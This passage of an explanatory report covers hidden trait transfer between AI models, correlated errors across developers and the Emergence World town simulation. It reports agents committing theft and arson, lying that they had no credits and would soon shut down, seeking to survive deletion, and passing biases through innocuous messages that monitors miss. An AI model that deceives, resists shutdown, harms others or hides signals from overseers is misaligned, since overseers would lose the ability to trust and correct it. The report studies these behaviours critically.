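| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

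Traits can pass between models without a common origin, but the transfer is rarer and much weaker. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models far smaller than those behind commercial agents.

Traits pass between different models more easily still when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the words it wrote. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way. In 13 pairs, the teacher from another model transmitted more than a teacher from the student's own base model. Some of this transfer is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and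 colleagues left the animal names out of a version of this training, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. A company has such probabilities for its own models and can compute them for any model with published weights, but it seldom has them for a rival's closed model.

Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from teacher to student. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues (2026), the teacher answered everyday instructions while its system prompt favoured a subject such as the United Kingdom. A filter removed every answer that referred to that subject, but the preference still reached students from other model families. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the filtered text, which people and AI judges could often identify. Because these traces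 carry meaning, a model of any origin can pick them up. Feng and colleagues also found transfer between different base models through numbers alone, but it was weak.

### Reading messages instead of training on them

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested messages between agents rather than training, which all the experiments so far had tested. They arranged six agents, all on Qwen2.5-7B, in a chain in which each agent wrote to the next. Only the first agent's system prompt told it to favour a certain three-digit number. They had picked numbers that made this model more likely to name a given animal, such as 613 for lions. They discarded the runs, under 1%, in which any message named the animal.

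They then asked each agent for its favourite animal, with the messages still in its context. Talking about any number changed the answers, so the fair comparison is with randomly chosen numbers. The first agent named the lion about 20 times as often with the selected numbers as with random ones, the second about six times as often, and the sixth about twice as often. The best numbers still had a clear effect on the sixth agent for only three of ten animals.

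A test with more serious content produced a smaller effect. Weckbecker and colleagues chose numbers that made the model more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions, and passed them along a chain of three agents. The average gap in accuracy between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% to between 70% and 75%, whichever kind of number the agents discussed.

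These agents' weights never changed, so the bias depended on the messages in their context. Anyone reading those messages would have seen agents praising the number 613, but not the connection with lions. Weckbecker and colleagues expect that in a mixed population, agents on other models could pick up the preference for the number but not the one for lions, because each model has its own associations. They used Qwen and Llama models but never in the same chain, so they did not test this.

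Open persuasion can in principle work between models of any origin, since any language model can read an argument. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), system prompts gave the starting agents a belief, such as a deep love of whales or AI supremacy, and a drive to spread it. A monitor can look for beliefs that agents state in words. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found the risk from ideas spreading between agents easy to mitigate at present, but expects hidden associations to be much harder to filter or monitor.

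### Who could find an inherited trait

Agents from competing companies can share an origin without either company knowing it, because many companies fine-tune the same published base model. A single developer's large and small models, however, cannot start from identical weights, because they have different numbers of weights.

The developer usually knows which of its models descend from which, and which model wrote the training data. It can train a control student on data from an unbiased teacher and compare the two students. Outsiders can do the same with published weights, as nearly all the follow-up studies did, and Cloud and colleagues did it with OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. An outsider who has only the data sees lists of numbers, and in these experiments the trait passed even though the data had been strictly filtered.

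A developer can test for the trait and still miss it. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only about 1% under Qwen's usual prompt, which is below the original model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when they had to answer in one word, but included the teacher's favourite animal in everyday replies such as short stories.

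Ordinary training choices also affect how strongly traits transfer. Nief and colleagues attributed the transfer to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, because it vanished when they retrained all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this because full retraining also transmitted the preference when they used enough data. With 25,800 examples, however, their fully retrained student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for their most restricted LoRA student. Penalties that hold a model close to its starting point, which a developer might add as a safeguard, made the transfer stronger.

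Deployed agents do not normally train on each other's output, so two copies that meet in a marketplace will not pass on traits in this way. The risk arises when a developer uses one model's output to train the next, because every instance of the new model then inherits the same trait. Anderson raises the possibility that a model with some exposure to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents could pass traces of that behaviour to its successors through the training data it writes, even after filtering.

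## Errors shared by models from different developers

Copies of one model often make the same choice, and hidden traits pass most easily between models with a common origin. These findings suggest using models from several developers as a simple safeguard, so that one model's mistake is not repeated by all the others. This works only if models from different developers tend to fail on different things.

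### When a better shared adviser leaves everyone worse off

A group can be worse off when its members all rely on the same accurate source of advice, even under ordinary conditions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

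Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Both follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

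| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 6.19 each. This is slightly less than the 6.21 each would get if both kept their less accurate evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

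The loss comes from the firm that hires last. If it shares the ranking, it has to take the runner-up on the list. If it has its own ranking, it gets its own top candidate whenever the two rankings disagree about who is best. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the top two candidates on the late firm's own ranking, and σ₁ the value of the candidate at the top of the early firm's ranking. If the rankings are equally accurate, the late firm's gain from judging independently is

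E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)],

the average gap between its top two candidates, counted only when the firms disagree about the best one. Under the Mallows model this is always positive, so a shared algorithm has to be more accurate by some margin before sharing it pays. With a factor of 2.3 instead of 2.2, both firms in the example would get 6.25 and be better off with the algorithm.

The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small and does not always occur. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss is about 4%. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under some others it can help. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing their own advice get at least half of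 the best achievable total value, for any number of firms, provided that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. This guarantee covers only the total, so an applicant whom the shared algorithm misjudges may still lose every job.

The hiring model compares one shared ranking with fully independent rankings. AI models from different developers fall between these two cases, and comparing their answers to the same questions can show how close they are to each.

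### How often two models give the same wrong answer

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

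"Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on leaderboard questions that both got wrong. HELM questions have three wrong options, so if these were equally tempting and the models chose independently, they would match one third of the time. The actual rate was 60%. Most of the Hugging Face questions had nine wrong options, which lowered the chance rate to 12.7%, but models matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

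They then estimated how much each feature of a pair added to this rate, with the others held fixed. The table gives the increases in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture (basic network design) | 7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On HELM, which includes the best-known commercial models, the rate of shared errors was high between models from different developers and only slightly higher between models from the same developer. Accuracy mattered much more, so a company that buys the two strongest models from rival developers may get more overlap in errors than if it had bought two average ones.

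Models from different developers may also be related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. This comparison overstates the effect of shared mistakes, because the 20% includes weak applicants whom every firm should rank low.

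### Forecasts, estimates and verdicts

Shared errors also appear when models give a number instead of choosing an option. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation. Spiro estimates that the three models together are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, while Kish's correction for clustered samples gives about 1.2.

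These correlations probably overstate how alike the models' flaws are. Spiro measured each error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that many events each have a true chance of 50%, and that one model always forecasts 45% and the other always forecasts 55%. When an event happens, the errors are −0.55 and −0.45, and when it does not, they are 0.45 and 0.55. The errors are perfectly correlated, even though one model's forecasts are too low and the other's are too high. Much of the correlation can thus come from events that nobody could have predicted with confidence. Spiro also found a shared bias that is harder to explain this way. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

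Questions with fixed numerical answers avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors correlated at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. By the same correction, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth about 1.65. Even a large mixture of models was worth less than two independent sources. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

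*Agreement Overstates Evidence* had AI judges pick the better of two answers and found that shared errors depended more on capability than on developer. The errors of the most capable judges correlated at 0.42 when the judges came from different companies and at 0.40 when both were versions of Gemini. The correlation between these judges and weaker ones with published weights was only 0.07. The experiment did not identify the cause. Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong, which would make accurate judges seem to err together. The Fermi study checked for this in its own data and found suspicious answers for 5.5% of its questions, too few to explain most of the shared error.

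### How much agreement is too much

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge how researchers measure excess agreement between models. They argue that whether models agree "more than chance" depends on what the analyst assumes chance would produce.

Models from different developers can make correlated errors simply because some questions are harder than others. For example, a test might have equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions right and 10% of the hard ones, and their answers are independent within each group. Each scores 50% overall, so an analyst who knows only these scores would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on half the questions. This will actually happen on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), and the models' errors will correlate at 0.64.

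The same applies to the choice of wrong option. If one of three wrong options accounts for three quarters of all mistakes and the other two share the rest equally, two independent models that both miss the question will choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate on HELM.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with somewhat more models than before. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Here they estimated a difficulty for each answer option, so the method could also account for tempting wrong answers. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned from strongly positive to slightly negative.

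This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, those models seemed unrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared when the sample also included other developers' models, which got some of those questions right. The method can therefore miss similarity when all the models in the sample are similar. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise analysts to choose a baseline based on their beliefs about how models work, to try several reasonable ones, and to investigate when the results differ.

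A preference for certain answer letters can also make models' errors appear linked. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern followed the letter rather than the question when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B.

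Several findings hold up against the objection that correlated errors only reflect questions that are hard for every model. In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched who had built them and how, but not their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues therefore conclude that some of the similarity there is real, but they say the question cannot be settled from the HELM data. Comparing pairs of models on the same questions is also less vulnerable to this objection than comparing models with chance. If difficulty common to all models had caused the correlation among the best judges, their errors should also have correlated with those of weaker judges, but they mostly did not.

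The link between accuracy and agreement is less certain. Strong models miss few easy questions, so the questions they do miss may have an especially plausible wrong option.

Models may fail together because the cases are hard or because they learned from the same text. The damage is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a case is hard for every available model, another developer's model won't help, though a person or a reliable database might.

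### Judging models by their output

If a developer's name says little about independence, a deployer needs another way to choose models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose to compare the text that models write. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Their method has three steps:

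1. Compress a response from each of two models, separately and then joined together. If the responses share patterns, the joined text takes up much less space than the two separate ones.
2. Repeat this with the characters of each response in random order. This shows how much of the apparent similarity comes only from how often each character appears.
3. Remove that part, which leaves a measure of how differently the two models put text together.

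They then tested whether this measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. For each question, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often models in general chose each wrong answer, and counted only agreement beyond what that would predict. Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those least alike.

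The rank correlation between the measure and shared failure was modest, at −0.22. The correction accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for differences in question difficulty, so difficulty may explain part of the remaining agreement. A deployer can use the method without answer keys or access to weights, but Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a team of agents more reliable.

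*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports a 2026 experiment in which a judge on Google's Gemma and the larger judge on Alibaba's Qwen made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The researchers had expected an auditor on Gemma to share fewer errors with a Qwen judge than another Qwen model would. Replacing the judge's verdicts with those of a team of agents gained 10 percentage points where the errors of the two overlapped least and only 3 where they overlapped most. The low overlap came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one. The experiment covered only six arrangements, so the result is tentative, but it complicates Anderson's advice that a monitor should ideally come from a different model family. A different family is a reasonable first guess, but only a test of the particular pair can confirm that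 the two models share fewer errors.

### What teams gained from mixing models

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They gave seven sets of test questions to teams of two to 16 agents, which either voted once or debated for four rounds. The agents ran on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, each from a different developer. Some teams also gave each agent a persona, such as a careful logician.

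Sixteen identical agents that debated got about 66% of the questions right, while two agents that differed in both model and persona got 68%. It took four agents that differed only in model, or 12 that differed only in persona, to match the 16 identical ones. Two agents that differed in both also matched 16 identical ones when the teams voted.

Yang and colleagues suggest that mixed teams do better because identical agents mostly repeat one another, so their answers soon stop adding information. However, the score for identical agents is an average over three teams, one for each model. Only one of those teams uses the strongest model for a given test, while a mixed team may include that model whichever it is, which could account for some of the advantage of mixing. With 16 voters, teams that varied only the model beat the average single-model team on four of the seven tests and lost on the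 other three. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, they scored 60%, compared with 68% for the average single-model team. The three models are also small and old by late-2026 standards.

A majority vote of many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the correct minority often lost the vote.

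In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to those companies use agents for. Teams of agents reviewed computer code, job applicants or scientific papers. Each agent gave a score, read the others' comments and scored again, for five rounds. In all three tasks, the scores within a team became more similar, moved towards the ends of the scale and then became harder to change.

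This convergence did harm in each task:

- **Code.** The teams cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some types of flaw became more common over the rounds in code that the reviewers rated fit to use, and several of these were the same for different models.
- **Hiring.** One agent had instructions to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instructions.
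- **Peer review.** The gap in scores between favoured and disfavoured research areas widened with each round, and different models favoured the same areas.

Ganesh and colleagues then put models from different developers in the same team. They tried six arrangements for code, four for hiring and six for peer review. The harms persisted in all three tasks. They used only models with published weights, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, so closed commercial models might behave differently.

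Mixing models can raise accuracy, as Yang and colleagues found, without removing these problems. A second model helps when it gets right what the first gets wrong, but it cannot catch a security flaw that both overlook. When agents read one another's scores, some of the convergence comes from the discussion itself, which changing the model may not change. Deployers can address part of this by choosing what agents see of one another's work and when.

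When models overlook the same thing, the cause may lie in their training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses when several models trained on one dataset can be made to fail separately. Some mistakes come from chance in training, and retraining with fresh randomness can produce a model that avoids them. Other mistakes come from a gap in the data, and every model trained on that data will share them.

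If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group, a training set of 1,000 examples has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of including nobody from that group. If nobody is included, every model trained on that set may reject the whole group, however many models there are. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case only more data can solve the problem.

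Their theorem covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models. But the major developers all train on large parts of the public internet, which Spiro suggests as one reason for the shared forecasting errors, and their models may well share the gaps in that data. A deployer cannot fill a shared gap by adding another developer's model. It can run both models on its own past cases and count how often they fail together, without either developer's help.

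## Four single-model worlds and one mixed world in Emergence World

Comparing two models' mistakes on the same past cases doesn't show how the models behave after days of interacting. In spring 2026 the New York company Emergence AI tested this with models from four developers. It ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a single model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town used all four.

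The best-known result of *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is that Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but did commit some in the mixed one. The logs show that one Claude agent committed all of these crimes on one day, against the agent that had burned down its home.

### How the towns worked

Each town had more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The weather followed New York's, and agents could read the news and search the internet. Each agent had a record of past events, a diary and notes on its relationships. The ten agents had the same names and roles in every town.

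Agents could act only by calling tools, and there were more than 120 of them. About 30 were always available, such as those for moving around and sending messages. About 40 more appeared when they seemed relevant to what the agent was doing. Up to 50 were available only under certain conditions. For example, an agent could file a complaint only at the police station. The software enforced these conditions, so an agent could not bypass them by arguing.

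An agent's energy fell constantly, and if it reached zero, the agent died, meaning it stopped for good. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. It could also receive credits as a gift or steal up to ten at a time.

Agents made their own laws by voting. A proposal passed if at least 70% of all agents supported it, which in a town of ten meant the proposer and six others. A separate AI administrator then carried it out. Agents could vote to change the constitution, add a tool, create a new agent or remove an existing one, and removal also counted as death.

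### What counted as a crime

Akkil and colleagues count only successful punches, thefts and arsons as crimes, which excludes failed attempts and lies. The instructions told every agent that violence and theft were illegal, and the descriptions of the tools for the three acts called their use criminal or illegal.

The instructions also gave agents reasons to use these tools. Each agent had to keep up its "influence", which it could do by writing good articles, getting proposals accepted or asserting physical dominance, for instance with a punch. The instructions told the conflict mediator, Anchor, to use "physical confrontations" to create real stakes, and told the intelligence specialist, Blackbox, to take what it could. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. The crime counts therefore show how each model handled conflicting signals in a game that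 offered violence as an option, not how often the same models would break rules in an office.

### Results by town

The crime figures below come from the company's web page on the experiment, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
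| Grok | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | Few proposals, 55–85% in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favour |

The GPT-5-mini agents died because they did too little to earn credits and recharge. They made proposals but never voted on them.

Akkil and colleagues call an approval rate above 85% rubber-stamping, which would apply to the Claude town. The voting rule may exaggerate the rate. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer supported it, and the Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so some agents who would have voted against may never have had the chance.

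The Claude town was also less honest than its crime count suggests. Akkil and colleagues had another AI model flag possible lies in everything the agents did, then checked the flags against records of credits and votes. The Claude town had the most confirmed lies, including 18 in which an agent told others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when it still had some. The mixed town had 12 confirmed lies, none by a Claude agent. Claude agents were therefore caught lying more often in their own town than in the mixed town, although the mixed town had only two of them.

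### Who did what in the mixed town

The table shows which model each agent in the mixed town used, according to the paper's appendix, and the offences that Akkil and colleagues list for that agent.

| Agent | Role | Model | Thefts | Arsons | Other offences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 9 | 28 | 77 | 114 |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 11 | 25 | 66 | 102 |
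| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Horizon | Explorer | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

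Flora and Mira committed 91% of the offences. Anchor ran on the same model and had a role that invited confrontation, but committed only three.

The published figures are inconsistent. The offences in the table add up to 237, but the company's web page gives 352 for the same town. Flora has 28 arsons in the table but 56 in a narrative elsewhere in the appendix. A difference in definitions does not explain the gap, because the table already uses a broader definition than the paper's own. Kade's one "other" offence, for example, was a threat and not a punch. The totals are best read as approximate.

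Kade's 4,122 actions included three offences, all on day 10. By then Flora, which had been burning buildings since day 4, had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora, listing these fires, and then stole credits from Flora twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, took about as many actions and committed no offences. Lovely published a statistical analysis of aggression in the town on day 12, with predictions to be scored later, and also built a brick monument to the agents who had died.

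Emergence AI says that its Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world, but only one of the two agents did so, in one episode.

The comparison with the Claude town is also weaker than it looks. Kade committed no offences there, but it took only 1,826 actions. If offences occurred independently at its mixed-town rate, it would have committed none in that many actions about a quarter of the time. Its three mixed-town offences were part of a single episode, which makes a clean record even more likely. The nine other Claude agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, which strengthens the contrast, but they did not live alongside an arsonist.

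### What Akkil and colleagues mean by normative drift

Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for a change in how an agent behaves when the agents around it follow different norms. On this view, how well an agent follows rules depends on both its model and the agents around it. Their main evidence is the share of each model's actions that were offences.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
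|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The change in Claude got more attention, but the change in Grok was about a hundred times larger and in the opposite direction. If drift is real, it made the mixed town's Grok agents far more peaceful and its Claude agents very slightly less peaceful.

Akkil and colleagues explain the two changes inconsistently. They attribute the Grok agents' restraint to a "low-violation majority" around them, but when they praise the Claude agents for continuing their research, they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". The first description is right by number of agents, since eight of the ten committed fewer than ten offences each. But to attribute a rise in offences to the offenders and a fall to everyone else, they need a way to predict which group will matter.

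The levelling-off of crime in the mixed town also has more than one possible explanation. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the town may have developed some restraint. But the count stopped rising when seven of the ten agents had died. The dead included Flora and Mira, according to *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, from the investment newsletter Stansberry Research. The town would have become calmer without them even if no survivor had changed. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

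### Other explanations

Retaliation is the simplest explanation for Kade's behaviour. All three offences were against Flora, and they followed two fires at Kade's home. Akkil and colleagues call the offences retaliatory but treat them as an example of drift. If Kade had learned new norms, it should have become more willing to harm agents who had done nothing to it. If it was retaliating, Claude agents may always have been willing to steal from an arsonist but had no reason to in the Claude town. Kade's record fits retaliation better, though one episode can't settle the matter.

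Another possibility is imitation. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The Claude agents saw a great deal of crime, but they never set a fire, the most visible crime in town, and Lovely saw much the same events as Kade and did not join in. Kade may still have got the idea of stealing as a punishment from others, since Flora and Mira stole 20 times between them.

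The Grok agents may have fought less in the mixed town because fewer agents there would fight back, without any change in their own attitude to fighting. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back in the same minute. Theft and threats followed within 90 minutes. A feud like this needs two agents that retaliate. In the mixed town, only three agents ran on Grok, and Anchor was not one of them.

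The roles also differed. A model's rate in its own town averages over all ten roles, while in the mixed town each model had only two or three. Gemini had Flora, whose instructions included using resources to "destabilize rivals", and Mira, whose role was to run social experiments on the others. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher committed offences in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok town and in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. But the neighbours changed as well as the model. A cleaner test would keep the mixed town and swap the roles, for instance by giving Flora's role to Claude and Kade's to Gemini.

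The platform can already simulate a rogue agent, so a test of the retaliation theory would be easy to set up. Emergence AI could put one scripted arsonist in a town with nine Claude agents. If the Claude agents stole only from the arsonist, retaliation could explain the thefts without assuming that the agents had learned new norms. If they started stealing from one another, drift would be the better explanation.

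The cause may matter less than the result to a company that deploys such an agent. The agent broke no rules among its own copies but broke some when another agent attacked it, and a test with copies alone would not have revealed this. The remedy does depend on the cause. A developer could train an agent to report an arsonist instead of robbing the arsonist, but resisting a gradual change in norms would take different training.

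### What one run of one mixture can show

Emergence AI ran each town several times. Akkil and colleagues say that each town's overall character stayed the same across runs, while the numbers varied. They report one representative run per town and don't give the spread between runs. The Grok town would therefore probably collapse again in a new run, but Kade may not commit the same three offences. The published results don't show whether a Claude agent committed crimes in the other mixed runs.

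Emergence World tested only one mixture, out of about a million ways to assign four models to ten roles. The town might have developed quite differently if another model had played Flora, or if there had been one Gemini agent instead of three.

Most of the models were also small. Emergence AI chose the cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to limit the cost of running ten agents for two weeks, and the Grok town ran on a version without step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-range model, which may have given Claude an advantage. In the *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) described Claude as the safest model, but Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

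Scarcity was part of the design. Agents had to earn credits to stay alive and could gain influence by punching, which gave them motives that a team of office assistants would not have. Real agents do compete for limited budgets and computing capacity, though, so the scarcity is realistic even if the violence is not.

Akkil and colleagues also suggest that short tests could predict long runs, because the five towns had clearly diverged within the first week. That may be true of a town's overall fate, but a one-week test of the mixed town would have missed the only offences by Claude agents, which came on day 10.

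### The second season

Emergence AI started a second season on 29 June 2026. Its chief executive said in an interview, Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), that the ten roles would stay the same, that models from Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Mistral would join the original four, and that the company would introduce unexpected events. Emergence AI had announced in the project's code repository that this season would have larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, and another mixed town.

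The company published results from a second season in September. *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, by the Chinese financial journalist 杨, reports that the company ran seven identical towns for 16 days, each with different AI agents, and exposed them to phishing and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted a false report from other agents without checking it and voted to kill another agent. Some agents also looked for ways to survive deletion when they thought people might end the experiment. The second season adds evidence about how agents respond to shocks, but this account gives no result for a mixed town, so it does not show whether the changes in the first season's mixed town would happen again.

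### What an outside company could test and change

Emergence AI could combine the four models without any developer's help because it used interfaces that the developers sell to any customer. It created the roles, the rules and the town, and it saw every action and message. Akkil and colleagues released the prompts and logs so that others could check the work. Like the operator of AI Village, Emergence AI could test a mixture of models because it ran every agent itself.

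The results of the single-model towns did not predict those of the mixed town well. On several measures, the mixed town fell outside the range of the other four. Its agents published 360 posts, against 281 in the next most active town. They visited every part of the map in large numbers, and gave each other about three times as many credits per agent per day as the Gemini agents did. Only three of its ten agents survived, although five ran on Claude or Gemini models, and all the agents in the Claude and Gemini towns had survived.

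Whether the mixed town had more or less crime than expected from the single-model towns depends on the measure. If each model's agents had committed as many crimes per agent as in their own town, the mixed town would have had about 260 crimes, fewer than the 352 reported on the company's web page. If they had committed as many crimes per action, it would have had about 385, more than the 237 reported in the paper. The first method counts the Grok agents for only the four days they lived in their own town, and the two methods use totals that don't agree.

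Emergence AI could also have changed the outcome without changing any model. Akkil and colleagues recommend that the software block harmful actions instead of relying on an instruction not to take them. The towns' software already did this for voting and complaints. Removing the arson tool would have prevented Flora's fires whichever model the agent ran on. The operator of a real marketplace could set similar limits.

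## Agents trained with copies of themselves and then paired with strangers

Years before Emergence World, researchers who train AI to play games found that agents can do well with copies of themselves and badly with agents they had not trained with. The settings were simple enough for researchers to trace the cause.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing many games with copies of itself, and training makes the moves that earned a reward more likely. In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs. The gap between an agent's self-play and cross-play scores measures how much it depends on a familiar partner.

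### How self-play settles on a convention

Suppose two robots walk towards each other in a corridor, and each keeps to its own left or right. They score 1 if they make the same choice and pass, and 0 if they collide. If the partner keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns q on average and keeping right earns 1 − q, so keeping left is better when q is above one half.

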